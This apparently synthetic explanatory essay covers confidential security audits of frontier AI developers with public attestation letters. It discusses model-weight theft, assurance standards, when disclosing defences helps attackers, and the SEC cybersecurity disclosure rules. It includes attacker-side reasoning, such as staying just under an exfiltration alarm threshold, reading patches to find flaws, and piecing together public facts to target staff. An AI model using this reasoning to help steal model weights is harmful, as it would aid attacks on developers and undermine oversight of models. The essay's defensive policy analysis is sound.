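# Confidential security audits of AI developers with public attestation letters

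## The problem and the proposed compromise

In a confidential security audit with a public attestation letter, an outside assessor checks a company's defences without exposing them. The assessor writes a detailed report for a few readers and signs a short opinion that anyone may read. Auditors of company accounts have long worked this way. Researchers now propose the same for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Illinois has an audit law for such companies. How much an outsider can safely conclude from the opinion depends partly on details the assessor may have left out.

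### Model weights and their theft

A trained AI model is mostly a large collection of numbers, called weights, stored in files. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months of computation until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND described weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and wrote that an attacker who gets them has the "crown jewels" of the developer's work.

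Theft also ends the developer's supervision. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, filter dangerous answers and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Models that anyone can download already raise this problem, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) covers.

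Foreign governments are among the likely thieves. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that AI companies were recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. RAND's report covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations and identifies 38 distinct lines of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five levels of security, each harder to break than the last.

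Model weights are easier to guard than research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas know-how spreads through code, documents and conversation. That probably makes weights easier to audit too, because an assessor can ask where every copy is and who can access it.

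### Why a developer's word is not enough

Developers describe their own security. For instance, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on model weight security with a passage on notable controls, meaning safeguards or procedures that prevent or detect security failures. But almost nobody except the people who run the controls knows whether they work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in knowledge about companies' safety commitments, and notes that it extends to a company's own board and senior managers. Companies also gain from sounding secure. A careless company can make much the same claims as a careful one at lower expense, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes, so the claims alone do not help customers tell them apart.

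An honest company can still be wrong about itself. In August 2026 Anthropic corrected its previous risk report after discovering that a safeguard had not been running, a failure described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also disclosed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. It learned of this from an outside tip, after the access path had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the August document moderately reassuring, presuming that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot verify from a self-report.

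The difficulty became a public dispute in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report, which cited two people familiar with the matter, that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Yet in August the company had itself described state attackers with novel exploits as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, adding that no frontier developer meets that bar. That admission is easier to believe than a boast would be, since it doesn't flatter the company. Outsiders still cannot confirm the exact rating, because the independent reviewers lacked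 access to Anthropic's systems and the company would be judging its own security.

Publishing everything would settle such disputes but could make the developer less secure. Homewood and colleagues warn that someone could find weaknesses by studying a developer's suppliers, security systems and internal processes, which are the same things a sceptical expert would want to see. Brundage and colleagues add that many of the details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret, so most readers could not judge them. If the company publishes nothing, outsiders again have to take its word.

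### The precedent of company accounts

Investors face a milder form of the same dilemma. They want to know whether a company's profit figure is right, but they cannot inspect the underlying contracts and bank records, which the company has good reason to keep from competitors. An auditor inspects these records in confidence and signs a short opinion, which the company publishes with its accounts. The IAASB, the international board that writes auditing standards, explains that laws and stakeholders often require such an audit so that users of the accounts can trust the figures.

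The board's standard for subjects other than past financial figures, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), supplies the vocabulary for a security audit. An assurance engagement has three parties:

- the responsible party, which answers for the thing under examination (here the developer);
- the practitioner, who examines it (the assessor);
- the intended users, for whom the assessor writes (the readers).

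*The five elements*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, requires at least one reader to be someone other than the company. Nobody can name all the readers of a public letter in advance, which ICAEW accepts if the assessor can identify a typical one. Otherwise, the assessor may be unable to tell whether the criteria suit the readers. The typical reader of a letter on model weights might be a business customer or a legislator, who may want different things.

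The analogy with financial audits is weaker in one respect. Investors can read the published figures that the auditor vouches for, but a developer keeps most of the description of its security secret, so readers have to rely more on the letter. Still, ISAE 3000 requires that readers have access to the criteria the auditor used and to any company statement that the opinion refers to.

### One developer from start to finish

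Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to convince its customers that its weights are hard to copy. Larkfield and its assessor first agree on criteria, the written standard against which the assessor will judge the company. ISAE 3000 calls for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Larkfield's criteria include rules that two people must approve every export of weights and that employees who leave must lose access within a day. They also agree on the scope, meaning the systems, sites, controls and period that the examination covers. They choose Larkfield's two data centres from January to June.

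An engagement letter records these terms. If Larkfield insisted on limits so tight that the assessor expected to be unable to form an opinion, the assessor would have to decline the work, unless a law required the assessor to accept it. The assessor also may not agree to change the terms later without a reasonable justification.

The assessor's staff then come in under a confidentiality agreement. They read network plans and access logs and interview engineers, and Larkfield's managers confirm in writing that they have handed over all the relevant information they know of. Letting outsiders in also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though that figure covers third parties in general and does not show how often reviewers cause them. They suggest precautions including document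 rooms, escorts and a log of every file a reviewer opens.

Larkfield's written rule about departing employees is little evidence that the company follows it, so the assessor next picks 40 people who left and checks when each account was closed. Two accounts stayed open for nine days. Each is an exception, a case in which a tested control did not work as described. The logs show that nobody used either account, and the approval rule would have blocked an export anyway. The assessor therefore judges the exceptions immaterial, meaning too minor to affect a reader's decisions.

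The assessor sets all this out in the full report, which goes to Larkfield's board and security managers. The assessor then signs the public letter, which gives the opinion that Larkfield's controls met the criteria in all material respects from January to June and does not mention the two forgotten accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same division for AI companies, with unredacted reports going to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version going to everyone else.

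| Document | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The standard of judgement | Anyone |
| Larkfield's statement | Its claim to have met the criteria at two sites, January to June | Anyone |
| Working papers | Samples, logs, interview notes, the assessor's reasoning | The assessor, and any body with power to inspect the assessor |
| Full report | Tests, evidence, both exceptions | Larkfield's board and security managers, possibly a regulator |
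| Public letter | Scope, summary of the work, opinion, signature, date | Anyone |

Anthropic did something comparable with its 2025 pilot risk report, though without a formal opinion of this kind. It published a redacted version and let METR, an outside evaluation group, see the redacted passages as well. It also asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

### Levels of assurance and types of opinion

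Larkfield's letter offers reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, which the assessor states as a positive opinion. The company could have bought limited assurance instead, for which an assessor may examine fewer items, rely more on staff interviews and do little or no testing of controls. The assessor then states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the company's statement was materially wrong. That conclusion means little unless readers know how thoroughly the assessor looked, and ISAE 3000 requires the assessor to warn them that the assurance is substantially lower. For company accounts, accountants call a reasonable-assurance engagement an audit and a limited-assurance engagement a review. Masomo Msingi's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*, a reprint of the board's text, sets out this distinction.

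The opinion on Larkfield is clean, meaning it has no reservations. The profession calls such an opinion "unqualified" or "unmodified". An opinion with reservations is "modified", and its type depends on what went wrong and how widespread the problem was. If half the sampled accounts had stayed open while every other control held, the assessor might have signed a qualified opinion, concluding that Larkfield met the criteria except for the removal of access. If staff had also been exporting weights without a second approval, the failure would have affected the whole system, and the opinion would have been adverse.

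An assessor issues a disclaimer when too much evidence is missing to form an opinion. If Larkfield had lost its access logs for most of the period, the assessor might have found nothing wrong and still had no basis for an opinion. A smaller gap in the logs could have led to a qualified opinion. The assessor may also withdraw where the law allows, and then the public might see no letter.

A certificate is a different document from an attestation letter, although the terms overlap. Under the IEC definition, which comes from the international standards for testing and certification, attestation means issuing a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) describes certification as attestation by a third party, so every certificate is an attestation in this sense. Accountants use "attestation" for an engagement in which the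 company, or another party besides the assessor, measures the company against the criteria and the assessor gives an opinion on the result.

An attestation opinion gives readers more detail than a certificate, though neither guarantees that an attack will fail. A certificate records a decision that a company meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for managing information security. An attestation opinion includes a stated level of assurance and a summary of the auditor's work, and it can contain reservations.

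### Four conditions for a useful letter

The value of Larkfield's clean letter depends first on suitable criteria and scope. The agreed scope covers only Larkfield's own two data centres, so if it also keeps a copy of its weights with a cloud provider, a thief could take that copy and the opinion could still be accurate. If the criteria are only demanding enough to stop criminals, a reader could not learn from the letter whether Larkfield is protected against foreign intelligence services.

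The letter must also be detailed enough for a reader to notice such gaps. If it names the two data centres, a careful customer can ask about the cloud provider, but the customer has no reason to ask if the letter refers only to "Larkfield's systems".

The assessor also has to be free to report bad news. Larkfield chose the assessor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues want companies and auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

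Finally, someone has to check the assessor. Customers cannot see the working papers, so they cannot tell a thorough examination from a careless one with the same clean result. ISAE 3000 requires the assessor to keep a file detailed enough for an experienced practitioner with no earlier connection to the job to understand the work, but the file protects readers only if somebody with authority reviews it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could withdraw an assessor's accreditation (its formal recognition as competent and impartial).

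## What attackers can gain from published security details

A developer needs to keep an assessor's full report confidential only if its details would help a thief. The location of a poorly guarded copy of the weights plainly would. Other details would be almost useless to a thief, and withholding them leaves customers less informed without improving security.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limit

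In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can quickly change a leaked key, but a cipher's design is hard to replace, and too many people know it for it to stay secret. Publishing the design also lets outside experts look for mistakes. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) gives the example of RSA, a widely used cipher with a public algorithm. Cryptographers see its survival through years of attack as evidence that it is strong.

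A company can follow the principle of not relying on a secret design without publishing everything about its defences. Larkfield, an imaginary developer, can safely tell everyone which cipher protects its weights. But an attacker would benefit from knowing which server holds the keys, which engineers can approve an export and how much outgoing data sets off an alarm. Larkfield can't change these as easily as a key, and an outsider might need weeks of risky probing to discover them. Ideally its defences would hold even against someone who knew all of this, but few companies can be confident of that, so keeping these details secret adds some protection.

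### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, wanted to explain why soldiers value secrecy while many programmers dismiss it. The paper's main example is a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives the fall or sees it happen will walk round the pit next time. In Swire's model, secrecy loses value as

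- attackers make more attempts;
- they learn more from each attempt;
- they share what they learn more easily.

A firewall, which filters the traffic entering a network, does badly on all three counts because hackers can probe it thousands of times with little effort, see at once whether they have got through, and post the method online. An intruder can pass a hidden camera repeatedly, however, without learning that it is there. Swire therefore favours keeping intrusion detection confidential even where openness suits firewalls. The security newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001) likewise concluded that defenders made too little use of their knowledge of their own terrain, and recommended hidden attack sensors with a rapid response.

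Stealing model weights probably means getting past some defences that attackers can test repeatedly and others that they may get only one chance to beat. Attackers can send deceptive emails to Larkfield's staff every day and learn from the replies, but a failed attempt to copy the weights from a guarded server could raise the alarm and prompt Larkfield to change its defences. Details of how the server is guarded should therefore be worth keeping secret for longer.

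Secrecy is likely to protect developers least against the attackers they have most reason to fear, such as foreign intelligence services. Swire advises anyone facing a determined and competent adversary to assume that it will learn of any known flaw. According to the security experts Swire interviewed, such knowledge often spreads surprisingly slowly among less skilled attackers.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, also considers how much disclosure helps defenders, for instance by teaching them how to repair a flaw. The two effects together give four cases:

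| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: the facts are already easy to find | Open source: outsiders improve the design |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: secrecy is best | Information sharing: there is a real trade-off |

A flaw in software that thousands of companies use falls under information sharing, because each company has to install the fix. A weakness in Larkfield's own network is closer to the military case, because Larkfield can order its staff to fix it and hardly anyone else could use the details to improve their own security. Publicity might still push a negligent company to act, which Swire calls an accountability effect. Swire also warns that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society. An assessor with full access can privately apply some of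 the pressure that publicity would.

Critics have questioned whether Swire's model is usable. Shostack + Friends Blog praised the paper but objected that it is hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. This objection is serious for developers, because a company that doesn't notice an intrusion can't know what the intruder learned. A contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list dismissed Swire's analogies with physical security as worthless. But the argument about repeated attempts doesn't depend on those analogies, since anyone who runs a firewall can see repeated probes.

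### Attacks on published software flaws

The best data on whether disclosure leads to attacks concern flaws in software products. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, begin with the attacker's costs and gains. An attacker pays a fixed cost C₀ for code that exploits a flaw, then a cost c for each attempt, up to a maximum of κ attempts. A fraction n of computers have the flaw, the owners of a fraction θ of those have repaired it, and each success is worth ρ. The attack pays if

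κ × [ρ × n × (1 − θ) − c] > C₀

Suppose code that exploits a flaw costs $50,000, each attempt costs $10, the attacker can make 10,000 attempts and each success brings in $200. If 20% of computers have the flaw and nobody has repaired it, the attacker can expect to gain $30 per attempt, or $300,000 in all, far more than the code costs. Once three quarters of the owners of those computers have installed a repair, the expected gain per attempt falls to zero. Publishing a flaw can make the code cheaper, but it also prompts owners to protect themselves. It isn't possible to work out from theory alone which effect is larger.

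Arora and colleagues counted real attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They checked the traffic for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws, of which only 44 attracted any. They then compared flaws that were still secret with flaws that were public but had no patch. Disclosure added 0.74 attacks a day on each computer by one method, and 0.11 by another that allowed for fixed differences between flaws.

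Both figures are shaky. The larger one appears to contain a sign error. Average daily attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the calculation uses a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the estimate from 0.74 to about 0.25. The smaller figure is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09, so it could be due to chance. A third analysis, which accounted for time since publication, found that attacks on newly published flaws surged and later subsided.

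A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was published if no patch was available, but only 16 days after if the software maker released a patch at the same time. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers study the patch to find the flaw. A developer that announces a patch before installing it everywhere could help a thief attack the systems that still have the flaw.

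*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article for LSE's business blog. They compared flaws that discoverers had announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately to the software maker or security companies. Attacks on the publicly announced flaws started sooner and spread further, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same, probably because defenders also reacted faster. This is consistent with earlier research, cited by Arora and colleagues, which found that early disclosure led software makers to release fixes sooner.

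These results apply only partly to an AI developer. If Larkfield published a weakness in its own network, attackers would get the same head start, but there would be no other users to protect. Honeypots also can't reveal attacks aimed at a particular organisation or thefts by its own employees, which are two of the main dangers to model weights.

### Company disclosures and later breaches

*The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk* (Wang, Rees and Kannan, 2009) examined what companies write about their security in annual reports. It covered 62 companies whose breaches had appeared in the news between 1997 and 2008 and 62 randomly chosen companies without a reported breach. The researchers found 77 passages about security risks in these reports. Software grouped the passages by vocabulary, and a simple classification model then used the groups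 to separate the breached companies from the others.

The model was right about 77% of the time, compared with about 56% for always guessing "breached", so the wording carried some information. But the researchers chose the number of groups that gave the fewest errors, which probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Companies that used action words such as "implement" and "prevent" had fewer reported breaches than companies that wrote in general terms about "disaster" and "interruption".

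This is roughly the pattern one might see if attackers used annual reports to choose easy targets. It would also appear if well-run companies had more precautions to describe, even if no attacker read the reports. The study can't separate the two explanations. It also provides little evidence about technical details because, as Wang and colleagues point out, companies guard their specific security policies closely and disclose only general risks.

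Research on investors also doesn't show how much published details help attackers, because investors may ignore a passage that a thief would find useful, or respond to one that a thief would not. Wang and colleagues cite work by Sohail that found higher share prices at companies that disclosed security matters, but the link was not statistically significant in Wang and colleagues' own smaller sample. More recently, researchers at the University of Vaasa studied what companies report about how they govern cybersecurity, which US securities rules now cover. They found that the quality of the disclosures did not depend on whether a company had suffered earlier incidents, and that share prices did not respond systematically.

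Better evidence would have to come from attackers. Investigators might find a company's published report among a captured hacker's notes. A company could also publish the name of a decoy server that it mentions nowhere else, then watch whether anyone tries to connect. The closest evidence in these studies is the shorter delay before attacks on repaired flaws, and it concerns technical information that attackers could use directly.

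### How AI changes the value of secrecy

AI models that find software flaws and write code to exploit them reduce the fixed cost C₀ in the attacker's calculation. They also let one attacker make many more attempts. Secrecy about a flaw should therefore delay attackers less if they can obtain the software, as with open-source tools or a commercial firewall. The 16-day average comes from a time when people had to compare the old and repaired versions largely by hand. A developer would now be wise to assume that a published repair reveals the flaw almost immediately.

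AI helps attackers less with facts that exist only inside the company. A model can't work out from public code how much outgoing data Larkfield allows before an alarm goes off. But it can piece together job adverts, staff profiles and suppliers' press releases, so details that were once tedious to collect may no longer be worth hiding. Larkfield can use the same tools on its own systems and has the advantage of seeing all its code and settings, which is another reason to keep the settings private.

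### Which facts to publish

Swire's model doesn't produce a score for each fact, so the sorting below involves judgement.

| Fact | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control objectives, such as two approvals for every export | Now | Readers need them to understand the opinion, and they reveal an obstacle without a way round it |
| Number of staff with access to weights | Now, as a range | It shows how many people could leak the weights without telling a thief whom to bribe or deceive |
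| Names of security vendors | After the company stops using them, unless already public | They tell attackers which products to study and which suppliers to break into |
| Repaired weaknesses | After the company has checked the repair on every affected system | Others can learn from the mistake once it no longer offers a way in |
| Network layout | Withhold | It shows the route to the weights and is slow to change |
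| Detection thresholds | Withhold | A thief could stay just below them |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | Withhold until repaired | They offer a way in, and outsiders can't fix them |

Detection thresholds are the clearest case for secrecy. Suppose Larkfield's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and an alarm sounds if more than 50 gigabytes leave the network in a day. A thief who knows the threshold can send out 49 gigabytes a day and finish in three weeks. Without that knowledge, the thief must either go much more slowly, which gives someone more time to notice, or risk setting off the alarm.

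Deciding whether to publish vendor names is harder, because customers have a fair interest in knowing who else holds the weights. Larkfield's letter could state that one outside cloud provider has a copy, and whether the assessor examined it, without naming the provider. The conflict is sharper for unrepaired weaknesses, which both customers and thieves want to know about. The assessor can report that a control failed without describing how to exploit it, though even an adverse opinion without details might attract attackers.

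Combining facts that are safe to publish separately may make them dangerous. If the letter says that fewer than ten people can reach the weights, and a recruitment page shows an eight-person team that manages the weight servers, a thief has a good idea whom to approach. Larkfield could widen the range to "fewer than 50", which would tell customers less but leave the thief with more people to consider.

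## Where the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules draw the line

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which decides what public companies must tell investors, has had to sort security facts in the same way for thousands of companies. In March 2022 it proposed that companies describe their cybersecurity in every annual report and publish a notice within days of any serious incident. It received more than 150 comment letters, and many commenters warned that the filings would help attackers. The SEC adopted a narrower rule on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023).

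Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what company reports must contain, requires the annual description. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce urgent news such as a change of auditor, requires the incident notice. The company reports on itself in both, and neither item requires an independent opinion on its security.

### Warnings of a road map for attackers

The SEC's original proposal (2022) would have required an incident notice to state whether the attack was ongoing, whether anyone had taken or altered data, and whether the company had repaired the damage. Annual reports would have covered measures to prevent and detect attacks, recovery plans, and any changes made after earlier incidents. Investors such as CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, supported the proposal. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation,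 complained that existing disclosures were "scattered and unpredictable".

Business groups warned that the disclosures would help attackers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) wrote that publishing security policies and practices "could provide a roadmap for bad actors and hostile nation states". The SEC (2023), in its release explaining the final rule, cites five other letters that made much the same complaint about incident notices, from gas companies' associations, the software industry group BSA, the Energy Infrastructure Council, the Information Technology Industry Council and the paint maker PPG. A joint letter published by HIMSS (2022), a health technology association, predicted that detailed disclosures would give criminals and state-backed hackers "a trove of data".

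These letters warned that a notice published during an attack could alert intruders that they had been detected, which would make them harder to remove. They also warned that news of a weakness could attract other hackers, who might then attack every company that used the same supplier. Microsoft and the accounting firm PwC were among those who raised this second concern, which resembles the attacks that follow the publication of software flaws. The Energy Infrastructure Council feared that a company admitting it had no security policies would look like an easy target.

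The Chamber went further and argued that almost any public detail could help an attacker who combined it with something else, such as a flaw unknown to the software's maker. That is true, but the same argument would justify withholding nearly everything. The Chamber preferred a March 2022 law that requires companies in critical industries to report serious incidents confidentially to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. The SEC replied that these reports would help the government respond to attacks but would not inform investors. A company could therefore have to file a detailed confidential report with the government and also publish a short notice, much as an assessor might write a full report and a public letter.

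### What the SEC removed

| Filing | March 2022 proposal | July 2023 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Nature and scope of the incident, and when the company discovered it | Material aspects of its nature, scope and timing |
| Incident notice | Whether the incident is continuing and whether the company has repaired the damage | No specific requirement |
| Incident notice | Whether anyone stole, altered or used data | Only if material |
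| Incident notice | Effect on operations | Material impact, actual or reasonably likely, including on finances |
| Incident notice | Updates in quarterly and annual reports, including repairs and changes of policy | An amended notice, only for required facts missing from the first |
| Incident notice | No delay for national security | Delay if the Attorney General finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety |
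| Annual report | Policies and procedures for managing cybersecurity risks | Processes, in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them |
| Annual report | Prevention and detection, recovery plans, changes after earlier incidents | No specific requirement |
| Annual report | How security affects the choice of suppliers and the contracts with them | Whether the company has processes to oversee risks from suppliers |
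| Annual report | Whether the company uses outside assessors or auditors | The same, without names |
| Annual report | How often the board discusses security, and which directors have expertise | Who on the board oversees security, and how they learn of the risks |

The SEC accepted that extensive disclosure about a company's defences "has the potential to advantage threat actors". It replaced "policies and procedures" with "processes" in the rules, partly to avoid disclosure of operational details that attackers could use. It also decided not to require companies to name their security contractors or describe the contractors' services, since this might make the companies more vulnerable.

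The proposal would also have required companies to report minor incidents that became important in combination. The SEC dropped this mainly because companies found it vague and hard to apply, rather than for security reasons. Instead, it widened the definition of an incident so that a series of related intrusions counts as a single incident.

The SEC kept its requirement that companies disclose that an incident had happened. It acknowledged that a notice might still tip off an intruder, but judged that investors' need for timely information justified the risk. Delay also lets people who know about an attack trade shares before everyone else finds out. The SEC therefore shifted the notice's focus from how the attack worked to how it would affect the company.

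The SEC sensibly removed the question about repairs, since a company that answered "not yet" would give other hackers a reason to hurry. But making the answer optional only partly solves the problem. If companies that have finished their repairs usually announce it, an attacker can infer that a company that says nothing probably hasn't finished.

Better Markets and a second group also asked the SEC to make companies disclose whether a third party had audited their security programmes. The SEC declined because it grouped the idea with numerical measures of risk, which it thought unsuitable for mandatory disclosure but which companies could publish voluntarily. Its reason wasn't that the disclosure would help attackers. The rules require a company to say whether it uses outside assessors or auditors in managing cybersecurity risks, but not what they examined or whether they found serious problems.

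### How an incident notice works

Suppose Larkfield were listed on a US stock exchange and discovered on Monday 1 June that an intruder had copied part of its weights. The deadline to file, four business days, would start only if Larkfield decided that the incident was material, which means a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Larkfield would have to decide whether it was material "without unreasonable delay", so it couldn't wait until it knew everything or postpone a committee meeting to gain time. If it decided on Wednesday 10 June that the theft was material, it would have to file by Tuesday 16 June.

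Stolen weights could easily be material before anyone had lost money. The SEC gives the example of stolen intellectual property that causes harm gradually, as the thief sells it to others. But the materiality test concerns shareholders, so if a thief used Larkfield's model to help make a weapon, that danger would count only so far as it affected the company, for instance through lawsuits or a damaged reputation.

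Larkfield might state in its notice that someone had copied model files in May, that it expected to lose some customers, and that it was still estimating the cost. An instruction to Item 1.05 lets a company withhold technical information about its systems, weaknesses or planned response if the detail would impede its response to the incident or its repairs. The instruction does not let a company withhold information merely because it might help a thief. Item 106 has no such instruction, and protects companies mainly by requiring less information.

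In its 2022 proposal, the SEC offered this allowance only as an assurance in the explanatory text. The Chamber doubted that the assurance would help much, because a company in the middle of an attack would have to work out which details were vague enough to publish. The final rule made the assurance an instruction and requires fewer details. This reduces the difficulty, but staff may still have to make hard choices about what to disclose while they are trying to remove an intruder.

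The US Attorney General can delay a notice by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Many companies had wanted to make that decision themselves, whenever they judged that publication would do harm. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the second up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for national security. With all three delays, Larkfield's notice could wait until 14 October, and any further delay would need an order from the SEC. Other agencies, such as the one that handles cybersecurity, can ask the Attorney General for a delay but cannot grant one.

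### What companies then filed

Microsoft, which trains its own AI models, filed one of the first notices in January 2024. It reported that hackers linked to a foreign state had taken information from a very small percentage of staff email accounts, including those of senior leaders, and that it had removed the hackers' access. Microsoft had not yet decided whether the incident was likely to affect its finances. In March it added that the hackers had used the stolen information to access, or try to access, some of its source code and internal systems.

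In the first notice, Microsoft told investors who was behind the attack and roughly what they had taken, but included little that another hacker could use. It volunteered the method in a blog post, explaining that the hackers had tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account. Companies may therefore publish more than the rules require when they think it will help other defenders. The March amendment also supports the business groups' point that a company filing an early notice may not yet understand the attack.

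Companies soon began using Item 1.05 to report incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked them to report such incidents under a different item. Otherwise investors might mistake a precautionary notice for news of serious damage, or start ignoring Item 1.05 notices.

The annual descriptions are harder to learn from. Whether its defences are excellent or mediocre, a company can truthfully write that it has built cybersecurity into its risk management, hires outside assessors and has a process for overseeing suppliers. That may be why the University of Vaasa researchers saw no systematic response in share prices. But investors may already have known what the descriptions said, so the lack of a response doesn't prove that the text had no substance.

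More specific text may tell investors more. Wang and colleagues found a link between action words and fewer reported breaches. If it still holds, the SEC may have lost some of the most useful text when it dropped the requirement to describe prevention and detection.

### The SolarWinds lawsuit

Since no auditor has to test these statements, much of the pressure on companies to be truthful comes from the threat of lawsuits. Trade groups asked the SEC to let companies submit incident notices under a procedure with less liability. The SEC refused, saying full liability would make the notices more accurate. Its best-known case about security claims, however, concerned a page on a company's website.

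SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in its updates, which thousands of customers installed before the company discovered the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. SolarWinds had said in a "Security Statement" on its website that it limited employees' access to what their jobs required and enforced strong passwords. The SEC alleged that many employees had administrator rights and that the company often broke its own password rules.

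On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the Security Statement go ahead. SolarWinds had written the page for customers, but investors could also read it, and the judge held that its statements about access and passwords could have misled investors. He dismissed the claims about the risk warnings in the company's SEC filings, which warned in general terms that hackers might break in. He wrote that the law did not require more specific warnings and that too much detail could help attackers.

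The judge ruled before any trial, so the ruling had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* reports that the SEC ended the case on 20 November 2025, so the allegations were never tested in court. The case didn't test Item 106 or Item 1.05 either, because the attack took place before the SEC adopted them.

The ruling gives developers a reason to be vague, because SolarWinds's general warnings held up in court while its specific promises exposed it to a fraud claim. A cautious lawyer might advise Larkfield to write that it "takes security seriously" and to leave out its rule that two people must approve every export of weights. An assessor could have checked SolarWinds's claims about access and passwords by sampling accounts, years before those claims reached a court.

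### Which AI developers file

Several companies that train leading AI models, or their parents, file with the SEC, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, files as a foreign company. Foreign companies must file a similar annual description, but they have to report an incident to the SEC only if they have publicised it abroad or told a stock exchange or their investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when the rules took effect in 2023, and a company with no duty to report to the SEC does not have to make either filing.

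An SEC advisory committee wanted companies to include the Item 106 description in their IPO filings, because companies at that stage may face heightened risks. The SEC decided against this to reduce the burden on companies. A developer going public must still consider whether its cybersecurity risks are material enough to disclose, but it doesn't have to provide the full description until its annual report.

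Readers of these disclosures may still learn little about the security of model weights. Alphabet's annual report also covers a search engine, a video site and a cloud business, and Item 106 doesn't require the company to report separately on the servers that hold its AI models. A theft that would ruin a small developer might also be immaterial to a company of Alphabet's size.

The rules cover copies of a model's weights held elsewhere. If a thief took Larkfield's weights from a cloud provider, Larkfield could not treat the incident as immaterial just because someone else owned the servers. Depending on the theft's effects, Larkfield, the provider, both or neither might have to file a notice. Larkfield would generally have to report only what it knew or could learn through its usual contacts with the provider.

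### Attempts to repeal the rules

In November 2023, before companies had to file incident notices, the ransomware gang AlphV said it had complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose an attack. The gang could use the duty to disclose to put more pressure on a victim to pay.

Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee urged the SEC to withdraw the cybersecurity rules in March 2025. In May, five banking and securities associations asked the agency to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies (SIFMA, *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance*, 2025; SEC, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*). The associations argued in SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025) that the rule puts companies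 that have been attacked at greater risk.

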